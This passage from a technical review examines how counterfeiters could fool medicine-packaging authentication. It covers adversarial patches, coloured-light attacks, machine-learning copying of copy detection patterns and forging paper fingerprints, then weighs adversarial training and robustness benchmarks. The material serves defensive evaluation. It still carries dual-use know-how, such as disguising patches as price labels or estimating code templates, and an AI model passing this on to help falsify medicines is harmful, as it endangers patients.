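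Attacks without the print simulation worked better on number plates than on printer identification. Purnekar and colleagues explain that a plate detector relies on bold shapes that printing leaves intact, while printer identification relies on fine dots and noise. A packaging checker that examines logos and layout has more in common with the plate detector. A checker that examines printing dots would be harder to fool with altered artwork, provided that the dots are visible in the image. The Siena scanner recorded about 24 pixels per millimetre, and the dots would vanish if the software shrank the image as much as is common for CNNs. A developer who wants this advantage has to analyse close-up sections at full resolution.

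### Visible patches

An adversarial patch covers a small area but can use any colours there, whereas a faint pattern covers the whole surface and can change each point only slightly. Strong contrasts survive printing and photography much better than faint ones. Because the patch is visible, the attacker relies on people ignoring it.

In a real network, a small patch can outweigh the rest of a picture because the later layers can respond strongly to a striking texture in one place. The linear checker is less vulnerable. A patch covering 0.4% of the image would contain about 590 of the 150,528 inputs, and moving each of them by half the range from black to white would add only 0.29 to the score, well short of the 1 that the counterfeit needs.

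Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, exploited this reliance on texture in software that recognises groceries at a till. Of the tasks discussed here, this is the closest to recognising a medicine from its packaging. They took textures from pictures that were hard for the network to classify and used them as the starting point for a single patch meant to work on every product. Their digital tests used 83,739 images in 200 product categories.

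The patch covered about 0.4% of each picture and reduced the network's accuracy to 5.4%. Earlier patch methods reduced it to between 20% and 39%. On networks that Liu and colleagues hadn't used to design the patch, accuracy ranged from 22% on a close relative of the original to 74% on an older design. Simulating capture conditions during design made the patch moderately more effective. For example, when they included lens-like distortion, accuracy fell to 22% instead of 31%.

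They then printed patches, stuck them on four products and submitted photographs to the image recognition services of Taobao and JD, two large Chinese shopping platforms. The 80 pictures covered five angles and four distances from 30 centimetres to a metre.

| Platform | Correct without patches | Correct with patches |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 80 of 80 | 45 of 80 |
| JD | 76 of 80 | 44 of 80 |

This result is impressive because Liu and colleagues had no access to either platform's model. In one case, a carton of milk was labelled "decorations". But they report no photographs of the same products with a plain sticker, so covering part of the packaging may have caused some of the loss. The sample of four products is also small, and both platforms have probably changed their software since 2020.

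Like the attack on logo recognition, this one only had to prevent a correct identification, which helps an online seller more than a counterfeiter. A counterfeiter needs an authenticity checker to accept the counterfeit as one particular product. That is harder to achieve, and a later experiment gives an idea of how much harder.

### Hiding, creating and altering products

Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, tested patches on software that detects products in unstaffed shops. They trained detectors on 21 kinds of snack and 10 kinds of fruit, then set up a shelf of real snacks and realistic model fruit under a webcam. They varied the lighting, the viewing angle and the size of the patch.

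In each pair of figures below, the snack result comes first and the fruit result second. The digital figures are shares of objects or test images, and the shelf figures are average shares of video frames. All the figures are for the YOLO v5 detector.

| Attack | Effect | Random pattern, digital | Computed patch, digital | Computed patch, on the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The software misses a product | 34% / 39% | 91% / 95% | 69% / 78% |
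| Creating | It detects a product that isn't there | 0.3% / 0.6% | 35% / 45% | 24% / 45% |
| Altering | It mistakes a product for a chosen other one | 0.1% / 0.8% | 18% / 23% | 10% / 10% |

The random patterns show how much of the effect comes from covering part of a product. In the digital test, covering alone hid about a third of the snacks. On the shelf it had almost no effect, so the computed patterns caused nearly all the hiding there.

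Altering is the closest to passing off a fake as genuine, because the software has to detect a product and give it one particular wrong label. It worked in only about one frame in ten, but the rate varied widely between targets. Altering succeeded 59% of the time for the easiest target in the digital tests, and most of the successes on the shelf involved a few target products. A company that makes a packaging checker should therefore check the results for each medicine separately, since a counterfeiter needs only one that is easy to imitate.

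An attack that works in only one frame in ten could still fool an app that analyses live video and accepts the first frame that looks genuine. If frames were independent, the attack would succeed at least once in ten frames about 65% of the time. The real figure would be lower because consecutive frames look alike. If the app required most frames to agree, the same attack would almost never pass.

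Attackers without the detector's weights did much worse. When Na and colleagues designed patches on a different detector, altering attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, while hiding attacks still succeeded 50–56% of the time. They then trained a substitute on the target detector's outputs, which raised the success rates to 5–10% for altering and 62–72% for hiding. All the tests were digital, and the substitute came from the same detector family as the target, which probably raised the success rates.

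Applying the altering figures to medicines assumes that making one snack pass for another is about as hard as making a counterfeit carton pass for a genuine one. It could be harder, because an authenticity checker may flag the patch as a printing flaw. But a good counterfeit already looks almost genuine, so the patch has less difference to hide, which could make the attack easier. None of these experiments tests which effect is stronger.

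### Could a patch pass as a price label?

Liu and colleagues point out that shoppers are used to stickers on products. People are also used to them on medicine boxes, where pharmacies add price labels and dispensing instructions, and importers may cover foreign text with a translation. The patch in the digital check-out test was a sixteenth as wide as the picture. On a 150 mm wide carton that filled the frame, it would be about 9 mm wide, smaller than many price stickers.

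A patch's appearance is a bigger difficulty than its size. Computed patches usually look like dense, colourful noise, and a pharmacist may question a price label that shows this pattern instead of a price. Na and colleagues didn't try to make their patches look natural, and they note that doing so leaves the attacker fewer patterns to choose from and makes the attack harder. They also found that the colours of altering patches drifted towards those of the target product during the computation. A counterfeit carton already has its target's colours, so a patch might blend in better there than on a bag of crisps, although nobody appears to have tried it.

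Instead of using a sticker, counterfeiters could print the patch as part of the artwork, disguised as a decorative panel or an imitation security seal. A customer who rarely buys the medicine would have no reason to question it, though an inspector with a genuine box to compare would notice it more easily.

The patch's position matters too. In a system like Cypheme's, a detector first selects the region the classifier examines. If that region is the logo, a patch in the corner of the box can't affect the classifier directly. The attacker would have to place the patch on or near the logo, where it looks more suspicious, or use it to disrupt the detector.

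A checker that compares each scan with a stored reference should flag a patch, because it differs from the genuine artwork. But it would also flag legitimate price labels, so the developer has to let the software ignore some stickers, and a badly designed exception would give the attacker a place to put the patch. If the software ignores everything inside a recognised sticker, a patch there cannot affect the result, but the sticker may cover the flaw that would have revealed the counterfeit.

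A saboteur who can put stickers on genuine boxes can simply cover the product name. This requires no calculation and looks more like an honest mistake than a hiding patch does, although hiding patches were the most successful kind of patch on the shelf.

### Coloured light

Some physical attacks change the lighting instead of the object. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) impersonated people by holding printed portraits under coloured lamps. The recognition system checked whether the face was real or a copy, then assessed the picture's quality, then compared the face with stored identities. The right colour made the first stage accept a printed photograph as a real face more than 96% of the time, and 88% of the attacks passed all three stages.

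Cao and colleagues chose the colours with a search program that needed only the system's verdicts, not its scores or weights. During the search, they simulated changes in brightness, position and blur so that the colours would still work when photographed under different conditions. Other attackers average over capture conditions for the same reason.

Like a packaging checker, the first stage has to distinguish an original from a printed copy. But it probably relies on different evidence, such as how light falls on a three-dimensional face, so the 96% can't be applied to cartons. Using the attack on cartons also assumes that the attacker controls the lighting. This is realistic for an online seller, or for a distributor who shows stock to inspectors in a warehouse, but a counterfeiter can't choose the lamps in a pharmacy. An inspector standing beside the box would also see the colour of the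 light.

Cao and colleagues also surveyed industry professionals, who considered visible but easy attacks a greater threat to commercial systems than imperceptible ones. This agrees with evidence from phishing, where recolouring a logo worked better than computed changes. A smart bulb costs much less than a test print run, and the attacker can change its colour after every failed attempt.

### Curved, glossy and foil packs

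Most of this evidence comes from flat paper. Kurakin and colleagues photographed flat pages, and the number plates lay on a table. The printer identification tests used glossy paper, but a flatbed scanner held the page flat under a fixed light, so these tests are weak evidence about glare in a pharmacy. Liu and colleagues put patches on real products, including a plastic cup, but they don't separate the results by shape.

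The findings therefore apply best to flat, matt cartons. A visible patch on such a carton should survive an ordinary phone photograph, but a faint pattern will usually need to be larger or coarser than its digital equivalent. This assumes the checker is about as sensitive as the recognition networks in the experiments, which were trained for other tasks.

A label on a bottle is harder to attack. At 60 degrees round from the centre, the surface appears only half as wide to the camera, and a quarter turn of the bottle can move a patch out of sight. Attackers can include curvature in the simulation, and Purnekar and colleagues mention that Athalye's group fooled classifiers with 3D-printed objects, so a curved surface doesn't guarantee safety. But a counterfeiter can't control which way the bottle faces in the photograph, so they would probably have to repeat the pattern around the label.

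Glossy board and foil reflect light into the camera, and a highlight that saturates the image hides whatever is printed beneath it. On a blister strip, the highlights move whenever someone tilts the phone, and the pockets bend the surface in many directions. A faint pattern is unlikely to survive these conditions, but a high-contrast patch might survive in the gaps between highlights. The reflections also hide a counterfeit's flaws, so foil hinders both the attacker and the checker. None of the experiments here measured either effect on a blister strip.

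These experiments used office printers, so they also did not test the commercial presses on which factories print cartons, often with specially mixed inks for brand colours and a coat of varnish. A commercial press may reproduce fine patterns more faithfully than an office printer, which would help an attacker. However, its colours can drift during a long run, so a pattern that fools the detector on the first carton could fail on the ten-thousandth. A counterfeiter would discover this only by photographing cartons from different parts of the run.

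## Copying security codes and paper fingerprints

Some checkers test a feature that is supposed to be impossible to copy, such as a fine printed code or the natural texture of the carton, instead of the artwork. A counterfeiter can get past them without confusing any image model by copying the feature closely enough to match the manufacturer's record. Results on this kind of copying apply to medicines more directly than most results from shops and phishing, because manufacturers already print such codes on medicines and vaccines.

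### How a copy detection pattern works

A copy detection pattern looks like a small patch of black-and-white static. The manufacturer generates a random grid of black and white cells, called the template, stores it on a server and sends it to the press. A group at the University of Geneva has studied patterns about 7 mm across, with 228 cells on each side and one printer dot per cell. A pattern can sit inside a QR code so that one scan both reads the code and checks for copying, as *Printing variability of copy detection patterns* (Chaban, Taran and colleagues, 2022) illustrates.

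To check a pack, the software uses marks printed around the edge to line up a photograph of the pattern with the template, then measures how well the two agree. The simplest measure is the share of cells that differ. Others, such as correlation, compare shades of grey without converting each cell to black or white. The pack passes if the agreement is above a threshold.

Even a genuine print never matches its template perfectly. Ink spreads beyond the edges of each cell (dot gain), and a lone white cell among black ones may fill in completely. Someone copying the pattern has to start from this damaged version, and printing the copy damages it again. Suppose printing and scanning a genuine code turns 20% of its cells the wrong colour. If a counterfeiter reprints the scanned pattern, and printing and scanning the copy flips a random 20% of cells, the copy differs from the template in 0.2 × 0.8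 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cells. With about 52,000 cells to compare, the software could easily distinguish 20% from 32%.

### Estimating the template from a print

The protection depends on the counterfeiter being unable to undo the first round of damage, but dot gain isn't completely random. If a white cell surrounded by black ones usually prints as a slightly lighter smudge, a network trained on thousands of such smudges can learn that they are probably white cells, whereas a simple threshold would classify them as black. The counterfeiter trains the network on pairs of templates and their prints, uses it to estimate the template behind a genuine code, and prints the estimate.

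In *Adversarial Detection Of Counterfeited Printable Graphical Codes*, Taran, Bonev and colleagues had already found that some codes could be copied too accurately to tell the copies from the originals. But earlier experiments of this kind used desktop printers, and the industry assumed that codes printed at an industrial press's finest resolution would be too detailed to copy. In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns* (2021), Chaban, Taran and colleagues in the Geneva group tested that assumption on 720 patterns from two industrial presses.

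When half the cells were black, a simple threshold misclassified 18–20% of them, while the trained network misclassified about 6–8%. Patterns with fewer black cells were easier to recover, and the network's error fell below 2% when 30% of the cells were black. The researchers therefore used the half-black patterns, the hardest to copy, for the rest of the experiment.

In the experiment, the scores of copies and genuine codes overlapped. If the network's errors were random, the copies would be easy to catch, because an estimate with 7% of its cells wrong, printed with a 20% error rate, would differ from the template in about 24% of cells, compared with 20% for a genuine code. One likely reason for the overlap is that the network makes most of its mistakes on cells that the press tends to spoil anyway, so these mistakes barely lower the copy's score. One of the presses also printed some genuine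 codes noticeably worse than the rest, so a threshold low enough to accept them would let more copies through.

### How many copies passed

None of four simple similarity measures could reliably separate the copies from genuine codes. Chaban and colleagues then combined the measures in a classifier, which they trained first on genuine codes alone and then on genuine codes and known copies.

| Training and measures | Press A: genuine rejected | Press A: copies accepted | Press B: genuine rejected | Press B: copies accepted |
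|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine codes only, weaker pair of measures | 5.1% | 42.7% | 5.3% | 50.9% |
| Genuine codes only, better pair | 5.1% | 23.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Genuine codes only, all four | 10.9% | 26.4% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Genuine codes and known copies, all four | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The same attack worked much better against codes from press A, so a manufacturer can't judge its own codes from another company's results. In the earlier example of 10,000 packs, 100 of them counterfeit, the better pair of measures on press A would pass about 24 counterfeits and reject about 500 genuine packs. Using known copies improved the results on both presses, but Chaban and colleagues considered even the best result inadequate for large-scale use. A false-reject rate of 0.2% would mean rejecting 20,000 of every ten million genuine packs sold.

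A classifier trained with all four measures on genuine codes from one press rejected more than 99% of the genuine codes from the other. A manufacturer that moves some of its printing to another factory could therefore cause many false alarms without any attack.

The experiment favoured the attacker, who had the same presses, scanners and algorithms as the manufacturer and access to original templates for training. *Detection of Information Hiding at Anti-Copying 2D Barcodes* (2020) objects that a counterfeiter would find it extremely hard to get the digital originals. But Chaban and colleagues point out that a counterfeiter who can use a similar press can print random patterns and learn from those instead. Access to a suitable press is then the harder condition to meet, and the experiment doesn't show how well the attack works with a cheaper one.

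The checks, however, used a flatbed scanner limited to a resolution that a phone might reach. A patient's phone would probably have taken worse pictures, which would usually have made copies harder to detect.

### Training without known fakes

In *Mobile authentication of copy detection patterns*, Taran, Tutt and colleagues (2021) from the Geneva group printed 300 codes on an industrial press. They copied each code on two office photocopiers, using white and grey paper, which produced 1,200 fakes of four types. They photographed the originals and fakes with an iPhone XS under ordinary room light.

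A classifier trained on genuine codes and all four types of copy made no mistakes in the test. The researchers then trained it on one type of copy at a time. When trained on copies from the better photocopier, it also caught almost every copy from the worse one. But when trained only on copies from the worse photocopier, it accepted more than 99% of the better copies as genuine, because it had learned to separate clean prints from poor ones. A manufacturer that trains its classifier on the first crude fakes it seizes could have the same problem, and testing on similar fakes would not reveal it.

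One way around this is to train only on genuine codes. A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the genuine examples and rejects anything outside it, so its developer doesn't have to predict what counterfeiters will do next. Taran and colleagues trained one network to estimate the template from a photograph and another to predict the photograph from that estimate. Both networks made small, consistent errors on genuine codes, and the classifier drew its boundary around those errors. The best version accepted none of the photocopies and rejected an average of 0.14% of genuine codes, or about one code in the five test runs combined.

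The method could perform badly with poorly chosen features. One version rejected 41% of genuine codes on average, and the rate varied enormously between runs. The paper also didn't test copies made by a trained network. In the other Geneva experiment, classifiers trained only on genuine codes accepted up to half of such copies, so good results against photocopiers are weak evidence that a method would stop a better-equipped counterfeiter.

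The phone test also used much larger cells, each five printer dots wide. Taran and colleagues explain that the cheap phones common in developing countries can't resolve smaller ones. But larger cells lose less detail in printing, which probably makes them easier to copy. Codes meant for patients in poorer countries, where falsified medicines do some of their worst damage, must therefore offer less protection.

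### Better references for ordinary phones

The template is a poor standard of comparison because it contains no dot gain, blur or camera noise. The Geneva group's first defence against its own attack was to predict how a genuine print of each template should look through a particular camera. In *Assessing the Viability of Synthetic Physical Copy Detection Patterns*, Chaban, Pulfer and Voloshynovskiy (2024) trained a network on only about 40 printed examples to make these predictions, called synthetic references.

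They tested the method on 144 new patterns from each of two presses, using six phone cameras and a flatbed scanner. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen genuine code scores higher than a randomly chosen copy. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The table gives results for one press, with correlation as the measure.

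| Camera | Compared with the template | Compared with a synthetic reference | Compared with an earlier photograph of the same print |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XS | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| iPhone 14 Pro, main camera | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| iPhone 15 Pro Max, main camera | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| iPhone 15 Pro Max, macro camera | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flatbed scanner | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The synthetic references helped most where the template had worked worst. Chaban and colleagues warn that the perfect scores may partly reflect the small sample. They took the photographs with a purpose-built app that guided the user and saved uncompressed images, and they discarded about 5% of the photographs because the quality was too poor. Patients' photographs would probably be less consistent.

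An AUC can make a detector seem more accurate than it is. The paper sets no threshold, so it does not report false accepts or false rejects, but their rates can be roughly estimated from the AUC if the scores of genuine codes and copies follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUC | Error rate if false accepts equal false rejects | Copies accepted if the threshold rejects 1% of genuine codes |
|---|---|---|
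| 0.59 | 44% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 12% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 2% |

On these assumptions, an iPhone XS using synthetic references would still accept half of the copies at the lowest threshold that most manufacturers would tolerate.

The best results in the 2024 experiment came from comparing each code with an earlier photograph of the same print. Ink lands slightly differently each time a press prints the same template, so a counterfeiter who recovered the template perfectly still couldn't reproduce the variations in a particular print. But the manufacturer would have to photograph every code before the pack leaves the factory, and the customer's phone would capture it differently from the factory's camera.

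Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy (2026), in *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing*, deal with the difference between cameras. Their network takes the template and the factory photograph and predicts how the same print should look through the customer's phone. The argument for using both can be written as

$$I(X;T,E)=I(X;T)+I(X;E\mid T)\;\geq\; I(X;T).$$

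Here $X$ is the picture from the customer's phone, $T$ is the template, $E$ is the factory photograph, and $I$ measures how much information one thing contains about another. The extra term, which can't be negative, is the information about the print that is in the factory photograph but not in the template.

When the researchers compared blocks covering less than 1% of a pattern, photographed with an iPhone XS, the AUC was 0.52 with the template alone, between 0.74 and 0.77 with synthetic references, and 0.99 with the new method. With 9% of the pattern, the new method's AUC reached about 0.999, the highest value the test could measure. A check that needs so little of the code can ignore parts hidden by glare or damage, which would be useful on a glossy carton. The main test used codes from one press and two phone cameras, but the three methods ranked the same in a supplementary test with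 seven imaging devices.

In *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns*, Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026) report error rates for the 2021 patterns. Simple correlation with the template rejected about 30% of genuine codes and accepted about 28% of copies. The 2024 method, which they retrained with copies included, rejected 11.8% of genuine codes and accepted 6.4% of copies. Their own system, which identifies the press, or the combination of original press and copying press, that produced a code, rejected 12 of 288 genuine codes (4.2%) and accepted 3 of 576 copies (0.5%). The paper's main table swaps these last two rates, but its figures for the individual presses give the correct order.

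Almost all the rejected genuine codes came from one of the two genuine presses, and the system attributed them to the other. A manufacturer that accepted codes from either press could probably avoid most of these false rejections. The system also rejected every copy that Atoki and colleagues had left out of the training data, although only the combination of presses was new in those copies. The researchers tested the system with a scanner, and the system relies on its developer knowing every press a counterfeiter might use.

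These defences were all tested on copies made with essentially the 2021 method, so they have had five years to improve against an attack that has hardly changed. A counterfeiter who knew about synthetic references could train a similar predictor and adjust the copy to match its output. The factory photograph should be harder to defeat, because the counterfeiter can't learn the random variations in the ink from the template, but it also needs testing against someone trying to defeat it.

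Ordinary changes in production make the threshold harder to set. Chaban and colleagues printed codes on two presses in May 2021, November 2021 and February 2022. Scores for genuine codes were stable within one printing session but varied considerably between dates. The type of paper also affected them, and on one press the average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 depending on the code's position on the sheet. If a manufacturer lowers the threshold to accommodate this variation, more copies pass. It could instead use a different threshold for each position on the sheet, or scan new codes and discard the worst before packing.

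### Fingerprints in the paper

A paper fingerprint uses the carton's own surface texture as the security feature, so the manufacturer prints nothing extra. Nakra, Wu and Wong (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of these methods, attribute the texture's randomness mainly to the way fibres tangle as wet pulp settles on a wire mesh. The 2025 study by Nakra, Rashid and colleagues, whose pen-and-crumpling tests were described earlier, uses a medicine package as its running example. A patient, Alice, scans part of the carton with an app, which compares the scan with the record the manufacturer, Bob, made at the factory. The attacker, Mallory, wants either to make genuine packs fail or to make her counterfeits pass.

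Nakra and colleagues divide such a system into four stages:

1. Someone takes at least four pictures of the same small area with the light coming from different directions, and the software aligns them. Damage to the paper or to the alignment marks disrupts this stage.
2. The software works out which way each tiny spot on the surface faces. On a matt surface, a spot is brightest when it faces the light, so its changes in brightness reveal its slope. The result is a map of slopes, which an attacker could try to imitate with a generative model.
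3. The server stores the map made at the factory. An insider could steal it, or replace it with a map of a counterfeit carton.
4. The server compares the new map with the stored one and returns a decision. If it also returns a score, an attacker can use the score to improve a forgery.

Undamaged paper is highly distinctive. The study cites error rates of between 1 in 10¹³ and 1 in 10¹³⁰ for earlier systems, compared with between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for copy detection patterns. The figures for paper must be extrapolated from much smaller tests, because nobody can have compared 10¹³ sheets. They also cover only accidental matches between undamaged sheets, not deliberate attacks.

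Stickers and key scratches did less harm than the pen marks described earlier. A sticker over 10% of the patch left the average correlation at 0.34, above the 0.3 threshold for a match, but scratches over the same area reduced it to 0.28. A sticker over 25% reduced it to 0.20. Even 0.20 was distinguishable from the correlation between different sheets, so a lower threshold would allow some damaged genuine packs to pass, but it would also make forgery easier. The 2024 survey suggests that visible damage could serve as a warning, like a broken seal, although deliberate damage can look like ordinary wear.

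To make a counterfeit pass, Mallory uses the trial-and-error forgery described earlier. Without scans of similar paper, the fastest search took 11,742 attempts. With scans of 14 other sheets of the same kind of paper, the researchers could describe each map with 31 numbers instead of 40,000, which made the search much shorter. One version reached the matching threshold for all four test sheets, in as few as 416 attempts.

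That success raises doubts about how random the maps are. If the 40,000 numbers were independent, a forgery assembled from 31 patterns found in other sheets could reach a correlation of only about 0.03 with the map of a new sheet. A correlation of 0.3 requires the maps of different sheets to have something in common, perhaps smooth variations across the surface or traces of the scanner. The test used few sheets, all of one type of paper, so it is hard to say whether the same would happen with cartons.

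The forgeries are digital and do not reproduce the paper itself, so they would not fool an inspector who scans the actual carton with a trusted device.

Two assumptions limit how far the study's findings apply to medicines. The first is that nobody can separate the product from its packaging. Nakra and colleagues defend this by citing tamper-evident seals and future systems that might read the surface of the product itself, and they acknowledge that Mallory could otherwise swap the contents. The assumption is weak for medicines, given the refilled vials and bottles described earlier.

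The second is that nobody can clone the texture of paper. According to the 2024 survey, no known earlier work explicitly justified this, and the survey's own reason is that paper fibres are tangled. That is a good reason to think the same sheet can't be made twice, but a counterfeiter would only need an embossed or coated surface whose measured slopes correlated with the record at 0.3 or more. Nakra and colleagues leave such physical copies to future research, and mention high-resolution 3D printing as a possible method. The experiments also used résumé paper, so applying their results to medicines assumes that varnished carton board behaves similarly.

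### What a counterfeiter needs in each case

| | Copy detection pattern | Paper fingerprint | Image classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed from the manufacturer | One genuine printed code | Access to the app and its scores, or a stolen record | The model, a good substitute for it or many verdicts |
| Other requirements | A sharp scan, a trained network and a suitable press | Scans of similar paper and a tampered app | Photographs of packs and some way to test changes |
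| Physical copy demonstrated? | Yes, on industrial presses | No | Printed attacks work on similar systems, not yet shown on medicine packs |
| Reuse | The same copied code on any number of cartons | A new forgery for each record | The same pattern on many cartons |
| Cost to the manufacturer | A stored template, plus a photograph of each code for the strongest check | A scan and stored record for every pack | No record for each pack |

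A counterfeiter gains more from additional genuine packs than the first row suggests. *Detection of Information Hiding at Anti-Copying 2D Barcodes* describes a stronger copying attack that combines several versions of the same barcode. If random errors affect 20% of cells in each print, a majority vote over three prints reduces the error rate to about 10%. The improvement would be smaller in practice because dot gain affects all three prints similarly. Using a different template for every pack removes this advantage, and thousands of fakes with one copied code would then share a serial number.

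Hiding scores and limiting the number of scans per user would slow an attack on a fingerprint or a classifier. These measures protect a printed code much less. A counterfeiter can buy a pack, estimate the code's template and print copies without contacting the server, so the first scan of a copied code may come from a patient.

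## Training and certifying a more robust classifier

A developer can also make the classifier itself more robust, which hiding scores and limiting scans do not do. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images, which usually makes it much harder to fool but provides no guarantee. Certified robustness provides a guarantee, but only for image changes up to a stated size, which is small. Both methods have difficulty with counterfeits because a good fake already differs very little from the genuine pack.

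### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep the average loss on the training pictures low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low on the worst allowed version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for all the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's side of the contest, and the outer minimum is the developer's. One training step approximates both:

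1. The program takes a batch of labelled photographs and changes each one at random within the budget ε.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and runs a gradient attack on the pixels to raise the loss.
3. It keeps the attacked pictures fixed and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. It discards the attacked pictures and goes on to the next batch.

In the linear checker from earlier, a counterfeit with $z=-1$ has a loss of 0.31. An attack of 2 grey levels raises $z$ to 0.18 and the loss to 0.79, and roughly doubles the correction to the weights.

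In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2 grey levels each, with a total budget of 8 grey levels. The new weights from the third stage can make a different picture the worst one, but a classical theorem by Danskin guarantees that this stage still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a CNN, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

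The program has to compute new attacks at every step because the weights keep changing. Lee and colleagues retrained a logo recogniser on altered logos, but newly trained generators fooled it again. The attack also has to be strong. When Madry and colleagues trained a network on attacks made in a single large step, it learned to handle that narrow family of changes but had no resistance to attacks made in many steps. Some of their small networks, when trained on the strong attack, gave every picture the same label.

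### Robust accuracy on standard tests

A later method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the errors under attack into two groups, pictures that the model gets wrong anyway (natural error) and pictures that it gets right until someone alters them (boundary error). The loss has a term for each. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), it is roughly

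$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the set of scores for the original picture and $p(x')$ the set for the attacked one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets are. A larger β makes the scores steadier and usually costs some accuracy on unaltered pictures.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares such models by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The most popular test, CIFAR-10, consists of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The budget is 8 grey levels, or slightly less for TRADES. As of April 2026, the best model on this test came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

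| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Madry and colleagues had measured 45.8% with a 20-step attack, so their figure has held up well, but many other figures have not. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, under some settings, TRADES leaves a test attack without a useful gradient, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

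One recent score on the RobustBench leaderboard was inflated. MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after adversarial training, seemed to raise the Bartoldson model's robust accuracy to 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original model. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The best robust accuracy there is 42.66%, with 75.22% clean accuracy.

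ImageNet is closer to a packaging photograph, with larger pictures and a thousand classes, and the usual perturbation budget is 4 grey levels. The best RobustBench model compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy. It also uses MeanSparse, so its true robust accuracy may be a little lower. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy for a model with a billion weights trained on a billion images, but Bunzel's comparison does not include this result. The newest models on RobustBench date from 2024, so the list may lag behind current research.

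Progress has required a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, and a ten-step attack made each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The total exceeded 10²¹ arithmetic operations, or about a month of work for one top-end processor of that time running at full speed. A company could afford that for tiny pictures, but a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 49 times as many pixels, so the same training would take about four years on one processor.

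More computing power will probably not solve the problem either. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to many training runs and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored around 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like the object it was labelled as.

### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, because papers on robustness rarely report what the same network would have scored without the defence. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons overall use only a similar design, but every ImageNet comparison uses the same one. The averages also include old models. Two leaderboard entries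 that combine a robust network with an ordinary one have clean accuracies just above 95% on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies of 68% and 70%.

The large loss on CIFAR-100 suggests that packaging checkers may also suffer one, because the classes in CIFAR-100 are more alike than those in CIFAR-10, and a genuine carton and its counterfeit are even more alike. But the comparison gives no usable estimate for medicines, because a packaging checker has only two classes, which may help, and CIFAR-100 has fewer training pictures per class than CIFAR-10.

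Even a modest loss of accuracy would matter to the inspector with 10,000 packs, 100 of them counterfeit. Suppose adversarial training lowers the tool's accuracy on each kind of pack from 99% to 94%. It then flags 94 counterfeits and 594 genuine packs, so only about one alarm in seven is real, compared with one in two before. If the attack described earlier lets 60 counterfeits past the ordinary tool and only 20 past the robust one, the inspector checks 495 more genuine packs to stop 40 more counterfeits. In a month without attacks, the inspector still makes those extra checks but misses five more counterfeits than with the ordinary tool. A marketplace that accepts uploaded files has more reason to accept this trade-off than a customs office that takes its own photographs.

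### Small networks and few counterfeits

A checker that runs on a phone needs a small network, and small networks gain less from adversarial training. RobustBench lists networks of three sizes that one research group trained with the same 100 million synthetic images. Their clean accuracies differ by at most 1.4 percentage points, but robust accuracy is 58.5% for the smallest, 63.4% for the middle and 66.1% for the largest.

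The shortage of counterfeits to train on is a harder problem. Synthetic images can make up for it only if they resemble real counterfeits. A generator trained on a few dozen seized boxes would probably reproduce the flaws of those boxes, so the classifier would become robust only at recognising counterfeits similar to those already seized.

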